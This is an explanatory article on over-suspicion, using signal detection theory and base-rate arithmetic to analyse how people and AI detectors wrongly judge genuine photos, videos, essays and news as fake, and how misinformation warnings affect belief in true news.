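# The costs of over-suspicion: when people and detectors distrust genuine content

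## Two ways to misjudge whether something is genuine

Over-suspicion means doubting or rejecting genuine content more often than the evidence and the consequences of error justify. Both people and detection software can wrongly doubt photographs, essays, news reports or emergency alerts. In a minor case from July 2026, US senator Mitch McConnell had been out of public view for weeks after a fall. On July 12 his office released a photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility, beside his wife and holding a newspaper. Social media users claimed that the photograph was AI-generated or left over from a hospital stay in 2023, and cited the blurry newsprint as evidence. McCullough (2026) showed it to two forensic experts for *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, an article on the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They found no sign of AI generation,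 and one attributed the blur to resolution, viewing angle and ordinary camera compression. The page in McConnell's hand matched that day's Washington Post sports section.

When checking for fakes, a "positive" is a judgment that something is fake. Calling something real a fake is therefore a false positive, and accepting a fake as real is a false negative.

| | Judge says "fake" | Judge says "genuine" |
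|---|---|---|
| **Item is fake** | Correct detection | False negative (missed fake) |
| **Item is genuine** | False positive (truth dismissed) | Correct acceptance |

Each row of the table has its own rate. The detection rate is the share of fake items that the judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it flags. Neither can be worked out from the other, so a reader who is told that a tool "catches 95% of fakes" still doesn't know how often it flags genuine items.

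A single false positive is not over-suspicion, because anyone who flags items will sometimes flag the wrong one. Even frequent false positives can be acceptable. A bank that phones customers about odd payments may well be wrong most of the time, and few customers mind. How many false positives are too many depends on how common fakes are and how much harm each kind of error does.

### Discernment and response bias

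False positives can come from a judge who cannot tell fakes from genuine items and guesses, or from one who tells them apart fairly well but calls anything doubtful a fake. Better training might help the first judge, but the second needs to require stronger evidence before calling something fake.

Psychologists separate these problems with signal detection theory, which they first used to study perception, for example by asking listeners whether a faint tone was present. Applied to fakes, the theory is that every item gives the judge some impression of fakeness. Fakes give a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so some genuine items look faker than some fakes do. The judge picks a threshold and answers "fake" whenever the impression exceeds it. Discernment is the distance between the average impressions from fakes and from genuine items, and response bias is where the judge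 sets the threshold. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of jury trials, where instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt change jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

With "fake" as the signal, H as the detection rate and F as the false positive rate, the two measures are:

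d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ ("d prime") measures discernment and c, the criterion, measures response bias. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(84%) is about 1 because the point with 84% of the curve's area to its left lies about one standard deviation above the middle. Similarly, z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. A judge with a d′ of 0 flags genuine items as readily as fakes. A judge with a c of 0 leans neither way, while a negative c means the judge leans towards "fake" and a positive c towards "genuine".

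A person can catch more fakes without getting any better at spotting them by calling more items fake, and calling everything fake would catch them all. Someone with a d′ of 2 and an even-handed threshold catches 84% of fakes and wrongly flags 16% of genuine items. If they become warier and lower the threshold by half a standard deviation, they catch 93% of fakes but wrongly flag 31% of genuine items (the rates in Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example). If they lower it by another half a standard deviation, the figures are 98% and 50%. Discernment stays at 2 throughout, but if half the items are fake, overall accuracy falls from 84% at the first threshold to 74% at the last.

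A similar case appears in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 AI models on portraits that 1,667 adults had judged in an earlier study. Half of the portraits each adult saw were real photographs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of the AI portraits, compared with 84.7% for the adults, but it correctly identified only 31.8% of the real photographs, compared with 85.7% for the adults. These rates give a d′ of about 1.3 for the model and about 2.1 for the adults, so the model was worse at telling the two kinds of portrait apart. It caught more of the AI portraits because it was strongly biased toward answering "AI" (c = −1.10).

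A strong leaning towards one answer can also lower accuracy when discernment is good. A newer model in the same experiment, Claude Fable 5, had the highest d′ (3.41) and identified every AI portrait, but it labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. Its balanced accuracy, which gives real and AI images equal weight, was 88.6%, about the same as that of adults in their twenties. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower d′ (3.13) but a milder leaning, towards "genuine", and its balanced accuracy was 92.8%.

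Two systems can have nearly the same accuracy and make opposite errors. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, describe two language models that had to decide whether a request called for a software tool. Their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool, even when it should have, and the other used it on most requests, including many where it should not have. Advice to "be more careful" would suit only one of them. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports both sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) for a course on spotting AI images. Analysts' d′ rose by 0.36, while c changed by a statistically insignificant −0.12. This is good evidence that they got better at telling AI images from real ones and did not merely grow more suspicious.

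People also set different thresholds for different decisions. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng discuss a study of American Democrats and Republicans who read true and false political news. Participants distinguished true items from false ones quite well when judging whether they were true. They set a much higher bar when deciding whether to share them, but did statistically no better than chance at telling them apart, so their extra reluctance kept out true items as well as false ones.

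The clean split between d′ and c assumes that impressions of fakes and of genuine items both follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that plain yes/no answers cannot test this assumption, and that where it fails, d′ varies with the judge's bias. A small gap in d′ between two judges with very different leanings may therefore mean little. Much research on news also treats true stories as the signal, which reverses the labels. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, for example, a "false alarm" is a false story that a reader believed.

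### Base rate and precision

The detection rate and the false positive rate describe how a detector behaves on items whose origin somebody already knows. A teacher looking at a flagged essay has the reverse problem. The flag is there, and the teacher wants to know how likely it is that AI wrote the essay. The answer is the detector's precision, the share of flagged items that really are fake, and it depends on a further number, the base rate: the share of all items in that setting that are fake. Writing π for the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

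precision = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

The top of the fraction is the share of all essays that AI wrote and the detector flagged. The bottom is that share plus the share that people wrote and the detector flagged.

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. If 12% of the essays (1,200) are AI-written, the detector catches 1,080 of them and wrongly flags 88 of the 8,800 human essays. If only 1% (100) are AI-written, it catches 90 and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 human essays, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

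| Base rate | AI-written essays | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 12% | 1,200 | 1,080 | 88 | 92% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |

Every row uses the same detector. When the base rate falls from 12% to 1%, its false flags rise only from 88 to 99, but its correct flags drop sharply. High precision therefore doesn't guarantee that few people get hurt. Even at 92% precision, the detector puts 88 honest authors under suspicion.

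When fakes are rare, a detector's false positive rate matters far more than its detection rate. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives a similar example of a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Its precision is 95% when half the essays are AI-written and about 16% when 1% are. The detector in the table misses twice as many AI essays as Schnell's, but at a base rate of 1% its precision is still three times as high. The same arithmetic applies to image detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) puts the precision of one combined system at 13% when 1% of images are synthetic, compared with 57% for a single detector, because the combined system's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

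Real base rates vary a great deal. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI* (2026) reports that 19.4% of submissions from US higher education students scored above 80% AI-written on the company's detector, compared with 9.8% in the UK and 10.2% in Australia. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates for 65M Papers Illustrate Pervasiveness in Student Work* (2023) gives a figure of 3.3% across all papers in the tool's first months in 2023. Turnitin has since changed its detector, so the US and 2023 figures are not strictly comparable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) found that 56% of applicants to one American master's program in 2025 had submitted at least one essay out of five that a detector classed as AI-written. The detector had flagged virtually none in the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, when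 any flag would almost certainly have been false, however good the detector.

All of these figures are flagging rates, which differ from base rates because they leave out the AI-written essays that the detector missed and include the human essays that it wrongly flagged. In the table's 12% row the two errors nearly cancel, and the detector flags 11.7% of essays. In the 1% row it flags 1.9%, nearly double the true share. An institution that treats the flagging rate as its base rate will therefore overestimate cheating most when cheating is rarest.

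### Why missed fakes came first, and what the other error costs

Gawronski and colleagues describe research on susceptibility to misinformation as essentially concerned with why people accept false information. One reason for this focus is that experiments on lying have long found that people tend to believe what others tell them and can tell lies from truths only slightly better than chance, at around 54% correct. *A Survey on the Criteria Used to Judge (Fake) News* applies that finding to false news. If the public believes too readily, making people more suspicious seems like the solution. But Gawronski and colleagues want studies of any remedy to include true items as well as false ones. Without true items, a lesson that taught people to disbelieve everything would appear to succeed.

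People do not always lean towards belief. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, participants identified 79.2% of false news items but only 47.2% of true ones (c = −0.23), though these numbers are rough because the test had just two false items and four true ones. *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* argues that people are much more skeptical of true information that clashes with their beliefs than they are gullible about false information that suits them. If so, urging people to be more doubtful in general makes the larger problem worse.

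The most direct cost of over-suspicion is that people disbelieve the truth. After US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) recounts that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora labeled the photograph AI-generated, and that later verification confirmed it was authentic. Anyone who wants to dismiss real evidence can also exploit this kind of doubt, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

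False accusations also harm the people accused. Alimardani and Rigot describe Saeed Ismail, a displaced young man in Gaza who was raising money for food online. He spent hours defending his existence because garbled lettering on his blanket had convinced strangers that he was AI-generated. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) lists damage to students' academic and career standing and psychological well-being.

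Checking takes time as well. To clear the one McConnell photograph, PolitiFact consulted two forensics teams, ran the image through verification tools from OpenAI and Google, and searched for earlier copies.

People may also ignore real warnings. Alimardani and Rigot write that during the attacks of June 2025, Iranians distrusted Israeli notices of coming strikes on civilian areas by default, which put them in more danger. They had reason to be suspicious, because the notices were often vague or inaccurate, and spoofed official messages and AI-generated emergency alerts were circulating alongside the genuine ones. But dismissing a real alert could get a resident killed, a far greater harm than the night's sleep they might lose by believing a fake one.

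## How people judge real photographs and videos when they expect fakes

Researchers usually test people's judgment by showing them a mixture of real and AI-generated photographs or videos and asking them to label each one. Over-suspicion shows up only in the answers to real items, though papers on these tests tend to report overall accuracy first. In most of the tests below, people called between a quarter and two-fifths of the real items AI-generated. They may lean towards answering "AI", or they may just be bad at telling real from fake.

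### A claimed bias towards "AI"

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, recruited 87 people with no professional experience of AI, computer graphics or video production. Each person watched 36 short, silent clips in random order, replaying them as often as they liked, and labelled each one "real" or "AI-generated". The researchers did not tell them how many clips were AI-generated. The real clips came from stock and archive footage, and the AI clips were made with three techniques. Each kind of clip included film scenes, historical footage and natural environments.

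| Kind of clip | Number of clips | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Real footage | 18 | 64% |
| Image-to-video (a model animates a still picture) | 6 | 79% |
| Outpainting (a model extends a real video beyond its frame) | 6 | 49% |
| Text-to-video (a model makes the whole clip from a written prompt) | 6 | 43% |

Among the real footage, people were least accurate on nature scenes. They labelled only about 48% of them correctly and called the rest AI.

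The paper concludes that viewers showed "a general bias toward assuming synthetic origins", and its main evidence is the 64% on real clips. But weak discernment could produce that figure too, so we also need the answers to the AI clips. Averaged over the three techniques, the detection rate was about 57%, and the false positive rate was 36%. "AI" therefore made up about 46% of all answers in a test where half the clips were AI. The criterion comes out slightly positive, which means a slight leaning towards "real":

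c = −½[z(0.57) + z(0.36)] ≈ −½[0.18 − 0.36] = 0.09

This is too small to draw much from, but it certainly isn't a bias towards "AI". The viewers mainly struggled to tell real content from AI-generated content, with a d′ of only about 0.5.

The claim may hold for nature scenes. People called 52% of the real ones AI, along with 61% of the outpainted nature clips and at least 75% of the animated stills. They therefore answered "AI" more often than not for nature scenes, unless they recognized fewer than about one in twelve of the text-to-video clips. Sarfraz and colleagues suggest that AI models often make landscapes look pristine, and a real landscape shot to look its best might also arouse suspicion. But the test had only six AI nature clips, so one or two unusual clips could have changed the result.

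### Which way people lean in other tests

A larger test with newer AI clips found that, on average, people did not lean towards judging clips real or AI-made. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 US adults nine real and nine AI clips each, all of everyday scenes. The AI clips came from OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. People labelled 63% of the real clips and 62% of the AI clips correctly, with an average c of 0.02. Individuals varied a good deal around that average, though with so few clips per person much of the variation is probably chance. Xue and colleagues cite *Synthetic Realities* among the studies in which people tended to judge videos human-made. That is the opposite of the conclusion in the *Synthetic Realities* abstract, but closer to the study's data.

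Photographs like those people submit in consumer and insurance disputes gave nearly the same result. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real pictures of things like dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and used six image generators to make a synthetic counterpart to each. They showed each of 136 people ten real and ten synthetic images. Participants answered "unsure" 5.4% of the time. Excluding those answers, they correctly identified 64.2% of the real images and 65.4% of the synthetic ones.

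Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, made the AI images harder to spot by generating several from each prompt and keeping the most realistic. In 233 sessions of 20 images, 165 people averaged 54% accuracy. They mistook 44% of the real photographs for AI images and 48% of the AI images for real photographs, so they were close to guessing and had almost no bias toward either answer.

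In older data, people clearly tended to judge media as human-made. Frank, Herbert and colleagues surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out (*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, 2023). One group rated 16 real faces and 16 faces from StyleGAN2, an early face generator, on a scale from "definitely non-human" to "definitely human". Americans rated 74% of the real faces and 78% of the AI faces as human. The figures were 71% and 79% for Germans, and 61% for both types of face for Chinese participants. People in all three countries also rated most of the AI-generated audio and text as human.

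This leaning continued after StyleGAN2. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, people identified 62% of real face photographs as real but only 20% of ChatGPT-generated faces as fake.

Members of r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people debate whether pictures and videos are real, lean clearly towards answering "AI". In some posts, the submitter already knows the answer and challenges the others to find it. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, compared the community's overall verdict with the right answer for 285 such posts. The community wrongly judged 55 of the 166 real posts to be AI and missed 24 of the 119 AI posts. People who want to stump the forum probably pick real pictures that look strange, so the forum's error rate on real posts may not apply to ordinary pictures.

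| Test | Real items judged real | AI items judged AI | c (negative = leaning towards "AI") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues, US, faces | 74% | 22% | 0.71 |
| Frank and colleagues, Germany, faces | 71% | 21% | 0.67 |
| Frank and colleagues, China, faces | 61% | 39% | 0.28 |
| *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* | 62% | 20% | 0.57 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, video | 64% | 57% | 0.09 |
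| Pavão, pictures of people | 56% | 52% | 0.05 |
| Xue and colleagues, video | 63% | 62% | 0.02 |
| Tan and colleagues, evidence photographs | 64% | 65% | −0.02 |
| Elmas, forum posts | 67% | 80% | −0.20 |

Except for the figure Xue and colleagues report, each value of c in the table comes from the two rates beside it. The table counts "unsure" ratings from the 2022 survey as "AI", so it probably understates how far people leaned towards "human-made".

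Accuracy on real items varies much less in this table than c does. The people who judged ChatGPT's faces leaned strongly towards "real", yet they called 38% of the real faces fake, slightly more than the supposedly suspicious viewers in *Synthetic Realities* did. *Seeing is not always believing* had reported a similar rate in 2023, with people misjudging 33% of real photographs from the internet. People can do much better when they discern well. The adults who sorted portraits for Kim and colleagues called only about 14% of the real ones fake, and c was close to zero in every age group from the twenties to the sixties, even though discernment fell with age.

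The value of c varies so much partly because it depends on the fakes in the test as well as on the viewer. It measures how far the viewer's threshold lies from the midpoint between the average fake and the average genuine item. When generators improve, their output looks more genuine and the midpoint moves, so a viewer whose threshold hasn't changed seems more trusting. In the evidence test, people caught 93% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Combining each figure with the same answers to real photographs gives a c of −0.56 for Qwen's images and 0.20 for Gemini's. The false positive rate therefore matters more than c to someone whose real photograph is under suspicion.

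People's own accounts of which way they lean are also unreliable. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), one group sorted everyday images as real or AI, and another did the same with images of special scenarios. Afterwards, 70% of the first group and 89% of the second said they would choose "AI" when they couldn't decide. Yet both groups had labelled about 80% of the real images correctly and had missed 42% and 60% of the AI ones, respectively, so overall they leaned towards "real".

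### What makes people more suspicious

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed UK residents five videos of the actor Tom Cruise. Among viewers who received no warning, 34.1% of those who saw only real videos reported something "out of the ordinary", as did 32.9% of those who saw four real videos and a deepfake. A third group saw the same mixture after being told that at least one video was a deepfake. Only 21.6% of this group picked out the deepfake and nothing else, while 45% picked more than one video and 78% wrongly identified at least one real video as a deepfake.

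The 34% and 78% false positive rates aren't directly comparable, because the warned viewers had to name a fake, while the others only said whether they had noticed anything odd, which could have been the lighting. A comparison within the unwarned groups is cleaner, and it suggests that knowing about deepfakes made people more suspicious. Those who had already heard of deepfakes were about 12 percentage points more likely to report something odd, after adjusting for age and other traits, but they were not measurably better at noticing when a deepfake was there.

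Looking for fakes also changes how people watch. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched 20 clips to describe them, and then 20 others to spot AI. In one AI clip, a burning stick popped a balloon while the apparatus holding it changed from one stick to two. People who were just watching looked mostly at the balloon, while those looking for AI spread their gaze and spent more time on the apparatus. The spotting task always came second, so practice or tiredness may account for some of the change. According to the paper's text, people called about 31% of the real clips AI and about 36% of the AI clips real, although one caption swaps these two figures.

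The proportion of fakes in a test matters too. Most of these tests were half fake, and someone who expects that has good reason to answer "AI" about half the time. But if the viewers in *Sure Enough to Share?* kept the same error rates while browsing a feed in which 10% of clips were AI, only about 16% of the clips they called AI would be AI. They might well become more trusting in such a feed, but a test with a fixed mix can't show whether they would. A lopsided mix doesn't always bias people toward one answer, though. The analysts' course in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* used 50 AI images and only 7 real ones, yet it left c almost unchanged.

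Members of r/RealOrAI grew more suspicious over the year. The odds that they would misjudge a real post rose by about 16% a month. Their accuracy on AI posts improved at a similar rate, though that trend narrowly missed statistical significance, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. This is what we would expect if members became more willing to call a post AI but no better at telling real from fake. Elmas links the change to the spread of AI content, which would give members reason to expect more fakes.

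Subject matter can make people more suspicious or more trusting. In the evidence test, people rejected 51.3% of real receipts as AI-generated, but only 27.5% of real photographs of product defects. They missed 29.1% of the fake receipts. With damaged electronics, they rejected 31.2% of the real photographs and missed 43.1% of the fakes. These rates give a d′ of about 0.5 for receipts and 0.7 for electronics, so people were poor at telling real from fake in both categories, but they leaned towards "AI" for receipts and towards "real" for electronics.

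One possible explanation is that people were relying on flaws they had learned from older generators. Such cues can still make people doubt real pictures after they stop being useful for spotting fakes. Tan and colleagues note that distorted text is becoming a less reliable sign of AI. Real receipts have a lot of small, faded print, which may look like the garbled lettering of early AI images, although the experiment did not test this. The blurry newsprint in Mitch McConnell's photograph misled people in a similar way, and others have cited a supposed sixth finger as proof that a video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu was fake. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls detection "a moving target" because viewers have to keep learning new cues as generators change.

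About 70% of the reasoning in r/RealOrAI comments concerned visible or audible features such as lighting, anatomy and text. Only 4% concerned where the picture came from, which Elmas considers much stronger evidence. Some participants in the eye-tracking experiment became suspicious because "everything looks too perfect", which could describe any good professional footage.

### What forced choices leave out

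In most of these tests people had to answer "real" or "AI", so those who had no idea would still label about half the real items "AI". In three experiments in 2023, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (*Is Seeing Believing?*, 2026) instead showed Americans an educational video about viruses and only afterwards asked whether someone had digitally altered it, with "yes", "no" and "I don't know" as possible answers. Among people who saw the unaltered video, 10–14% said "yes" and 36–43% said "I don't know". If those who didn't know had been forced to choose and had split evenly, the false positive rate would have been about a third, much as in the sorting tests. The match may be a coincidence, because this was a single video and "digitally altered" covers more than AI. But it suggests that many false positives in sorting tests are guesses that people wouldn't act on.

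An "unsure" option may not help much when people know they are supposed to spot fakes. In the evidence test, participants rarely chose it, and counting "unsure" answers as non-accusations lowers the false positive rate only from 36% to 33%.

Sorting tests also let people pay more attention to each item than they usually would, and it isn't clear whether this makes them more accurate. Pavão found that quick answers were close to chance and slower ones were better. Tan and colleagues found the reverse, with accuracy falling from 72% among the fastest fifth of answers to 61% among the slowest. Participants in both tests set their own pace, so they may have taken longer on harder images. In a later eye-tracking experiment, *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), people watched every clip twice before answering. Their accuracy was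 78%, compared with 71% for similar clips that people saw once in the earlier experiment. A second look may well help, although the clips and participants also differed.

People taking these tests can't check who posted a video, search for other footage of the same event or ask a friend who was there, as they could in daily life. Many of the clips had no sound, and people in the evidence test couldn't zoom in. Wrong answers also had no consequences for them, whereas someone who wrongly calls a neighbour's photograph fake in public may have to apologise. These differences could make people more or less suspicious in daily life than in a test, so a false positive rate of a third doesn't mean that people disbelieve a third of the real pictures they see.

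Unspoken doubts about a video may still affect how people judge its message. In all three of the virus-video experiments, people who thought the video had been altered also tended to rate its message as less credible, with correlations of −0.25, −0.27 and −0.40. These figures include people who saw altered versions. They also don't show whether the suspicion or the distrust came first, since a viewer who already distrusts the message may look for signs of tampering.

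## What warnings and media-literacy lessons do to belief in true news

Tests of photographs and videos are about whether an item is authentic, whereas research on news is more often about whether a story is true. Participants in news experiments usually see a mix of true headlines and headlines that fact-checkers have rated false, and say how accurate each one seems. Over-suspicion in these experiments means rating true news as inaccurate. Governments and social media platforms publish warnings and lessons to reduce belief in false news, but these might also reduce belief in true news.

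### How much people already doubt true news

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 303 results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants told true news from false fairly well. On a scale from 0 (inaccurate) to 1 (accurate), they rated true news 0.60 on average and false news 0.36. Researchers often use this gap to measure discernment. A perfect judge would rate every true story 1 and every false story 0, so participants were off by 0.40 on true news and 0.36 on false news. They doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news, which Pfänder and Altay call a skepticism bias.

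In the full analysis, which gives larger experiments more weight, discernment was 1.12 standard deviations and the skepticism bias was 0.32. Discernment was positive in 298 of the 303 results, but the skepticism bias was positive in only 203. Among the 42,074 people whose individual answers Pfänder and Altay had, about 80% rated true news as more accurate than false news, and 59% showed a skepticism bias.

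The size of the bias depends partly on the response scale and on how the headlines are presented. It was 0.51 with four-point scales, about 0.22 with yes-or-no questions and close to zero with seven-point scales. It was 0.23 for plain text headlines and 0.56 for headlines with a picture and a short summary, as on Facebook. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* suggests that some of the doubt may be directed at social media rather than at the news itself. That could be sensible, since news on social media may be less accurate on average. The choice of false stories probably matters too, because fact-checkers tend to examine claims that somebody already found suspicious, and these may be easier to reject than most falsehoods.

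Whether the news suited a participant's politics made a larger difference. The bias was −0.20 for news that suited their own side, a slight lean towards belief that was not statistically significant, and 0.58 for news that suited the other side, a lean towards disbelief. Discernment was about the same for both. This fits the argument in *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* that people reject unwelcome truths more than they accept welcome falsehoods. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* treats this "myside bias" as separate from a person's general threshold for accepting a claim, so the same reader can be gullible about news that suits one party and over-suspicious of news that suits the other.

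### What happens after a warning, a fact-check or a lesson

In autumn 2022, researchers tested six kinds of message on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Two kinds were fact-checks, which either named the politician or outlet behind a false claim or focused on the claim itself. Two gave tips for spotting either misinformation or biased reporting. The last two were news coverage of misinformation, with or without the context that misinformation is not widespread. Each participant saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, and a control group saw none of the six messages. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true and two false political statements on a four-point scale.

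The researchers designed three of the messages to avoid casting doubt on true news: the fact-check that focused on the claim, the tips on bias and the coverage with context. The table shows changes in scale points compared with the control group, and a dash means the change was not statistically significant.

| Message | US: belief in false claims | US: doubt about true claims | Poland: doubt about true claims |
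|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check naming the source | −0.35 | +0.11 | – |
| Fact-check of the claim itself | −0.37 | – | +0.16 |
| Tips on spotting misinformation | −0.14 | – | – |
| Tips on spotting bias | – | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| News coverage without context | −0.14 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| News coverage with context | −0.27 | +0.13 | +0.14 |

The redesigned messages did no better than the ordinary ones. The researchers expected tips on misinformation to create more doubt than tips on bias, but the misinformation tips were the only message that did not significantly raise doubt about true claims in either country. Most differences between the paired versions were not statistically significant, so this isn't a reason to prefer one kind of tip.

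In the US, doubt increased by at most a fifth of a standard deviation. Only the two American fact-checks significantly widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims, and in Poland, coverage without context narrowed it. Effects in Hong Kong were mostly not significant. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, the changes had disappeared for both true and false claims. A single message therefore doesn't seem to make people lastingly cynical, but the experiment didn't measure the effect of years of such messages.

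A warning can also lower belief in true news when readers see no false news. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme, 2023) reports a January 2022 experiment that assigned 1,305 Americans to one of five groups. One group read a piece of misinformation, and another read the same piece followed by a fact-check. A third read a warning that misinformation was everywhere. A fourth read a media-literacy message explaining that misinformation can do serious harm but that few people encounter much of it. The control group read about the restoration of a painting. Everyone then rated the credibility of four true headlines from 0 to 100.

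People who had read the warning rated the true headlines as less credible than the control group did. People who had read the misinformation also rated them as less credible, unless they had read the fact-check too. Van der Meer and colleagues suggest that a fact-check makes the threat of misinformation seem less prominent. Readers of the media-literacy message trusted the headlines more than readers of the warning did, but no more than the control group did.

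The effect of reading misinformation came mainly from participants who read an article denying that people cause climate change and then rated headlines about climate change. The article may have persuaded some of them without making them suspicious of news in general.

Results for media-literacy lessons are less consistent. Hameleers (2023), in *The (Un)Intended Consequences of Emphasizing the Threats of Mis- and Disinformation*, showed 377 people in the US and the Netherlands either a true or a false article about immigration. Half of them first read a message that warned about false information and advised them to check sources, facts and logic. Americans rated the true article's credibility at 4.33 out of 7 without the message and 3.87 with it, while ratings of the false article stayed at about 3.5, so the message roughly halved the gap between true and false. In the Netherlands, ratings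 of the true article hardly changed, and ratings of the false one fell from 4.33 to 4.02, which was not a significant change.

The American result is weak evidence. The study had only about 47 Americans in each group and used one article of each kind. By a rough calculation, the drop in the true article's credibility among Americans was slightly less than twice its standard error. With the two countries combined, the change was not significant.

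A larger experiment found no overall effect. In *Striking the balance between fake and real*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) asked 1,105 Americans to label eight true and eight false headlines "true", "false" or "unsure". Some first read advice titled "How to spot fake news and misleading information". Others read a version that said most regular news can be trusted and explained how to recognize it. Each version came in a general form and a form about the war in Ukraine. None of the four messages changed belief in true or false headlines. Over-suspicion was common even without the messages, and 60% of participants rejected a true headline saying that US crime was at its lowest level in 27 years.

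In an unplanned analysis, Hameleers and van der Meer looked for effects that depended on trust in the media. They report that a general warning lowered belief in true headlines by 1.26 points on a scale from −8 to 8. That figure applies only to someone with a media-trust score of zero, because in their model the drop shrinks by 0.30 points for each point of trust. At the average trust score of 3.62, the drop is only about 0.2 points. General warnings may therefore make people who already distrust the media more doubtful of true news.

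People who issue warnings about particular stories may also flag a true one by mistake. Experiments in *O, what a tangled web we weave* found that these mistaken warnings made accurate news seem less credible and led people to discard it. Correct warnings helped people reject false information only slightly.

### Why a true-minus-false score can mislead

In many experiments, a lesson counts as successful if it widens the gap between ratings of true and false news. A warning that lowers both ratings equally leaves the gap unchanged, so it seems to have no effect even though people now believe true news less. The gap can also change while discernment stays the same. The table shows three readers who all have a d′ of 2 and differ only in response bias.

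| Reader | True items believed | False items believed | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very trusting | 98% | 50% | 48 points |
| Even-handed | 84% | 16% | 68 points |
| Very suspicious | 50% | 2% | 48 points |

A warning can change the score without making readers better or worse at telling true from false. If it makes the very trusting reader even-handed, the score rises by 20 points and the warning appears to have taught discernment. The score falls by 20 points if the same warning makes the even-handed reader very suspicious.

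It is therefore better to use each person's answers to calculate discernment and response bias separately. Altay and Pfänder, in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), registered a plan to do this with the raw data from earlier experiments on warnings, labels and lessons. By June 2025 they had gathered 13 experiments with about 18,700 participants, nearly two-thirds of whom came from a single paper on media literacy. In their presentation *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025), they concluded that it was not yet clear whether such measures help people tell true news from false or just make them more skeptical.

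### Evidence that lessons can improve discernment

Psychological inoculation shows people a small dose of misinformation and explains the tricks behind it. One example is *Bad News*, a browser game in which players pose as producers of fake news. In *How Effective Are Gamified Inoculation Interventions?* (2023), Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed experiments on *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!* Where the true and false items were comparable, playing did not make people better at telling true news from false, and players became more likely to call both kinds false.

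*Re-examining the bad news game* reports that in one experiment on the game *Bad News*, answers shifted towards "false" by 0.47 standard deviations, while discrimination between true and false news improved by an insignificant 0.09. The paper's own test with Indian headlines found no evidence of better discrimination. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* also found a shift towards "false", with little if any gain in discrimination.

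*A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation* (2025), a much larger reanalysis covering 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, reached the opposite conclusion. Both games and videos helped participants tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more skeptical or more credulous overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis, which he says covered just eight studies.

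The larger analysis deserves more weight, but the two may measure slightly different things. A lesson about manipulative language should help when false stories use such language and true ones don't, but less when both are written in the same sober style. The earlier reanalysis drew its conclusion from tests with comparable items, which may be why it found so little improvement.

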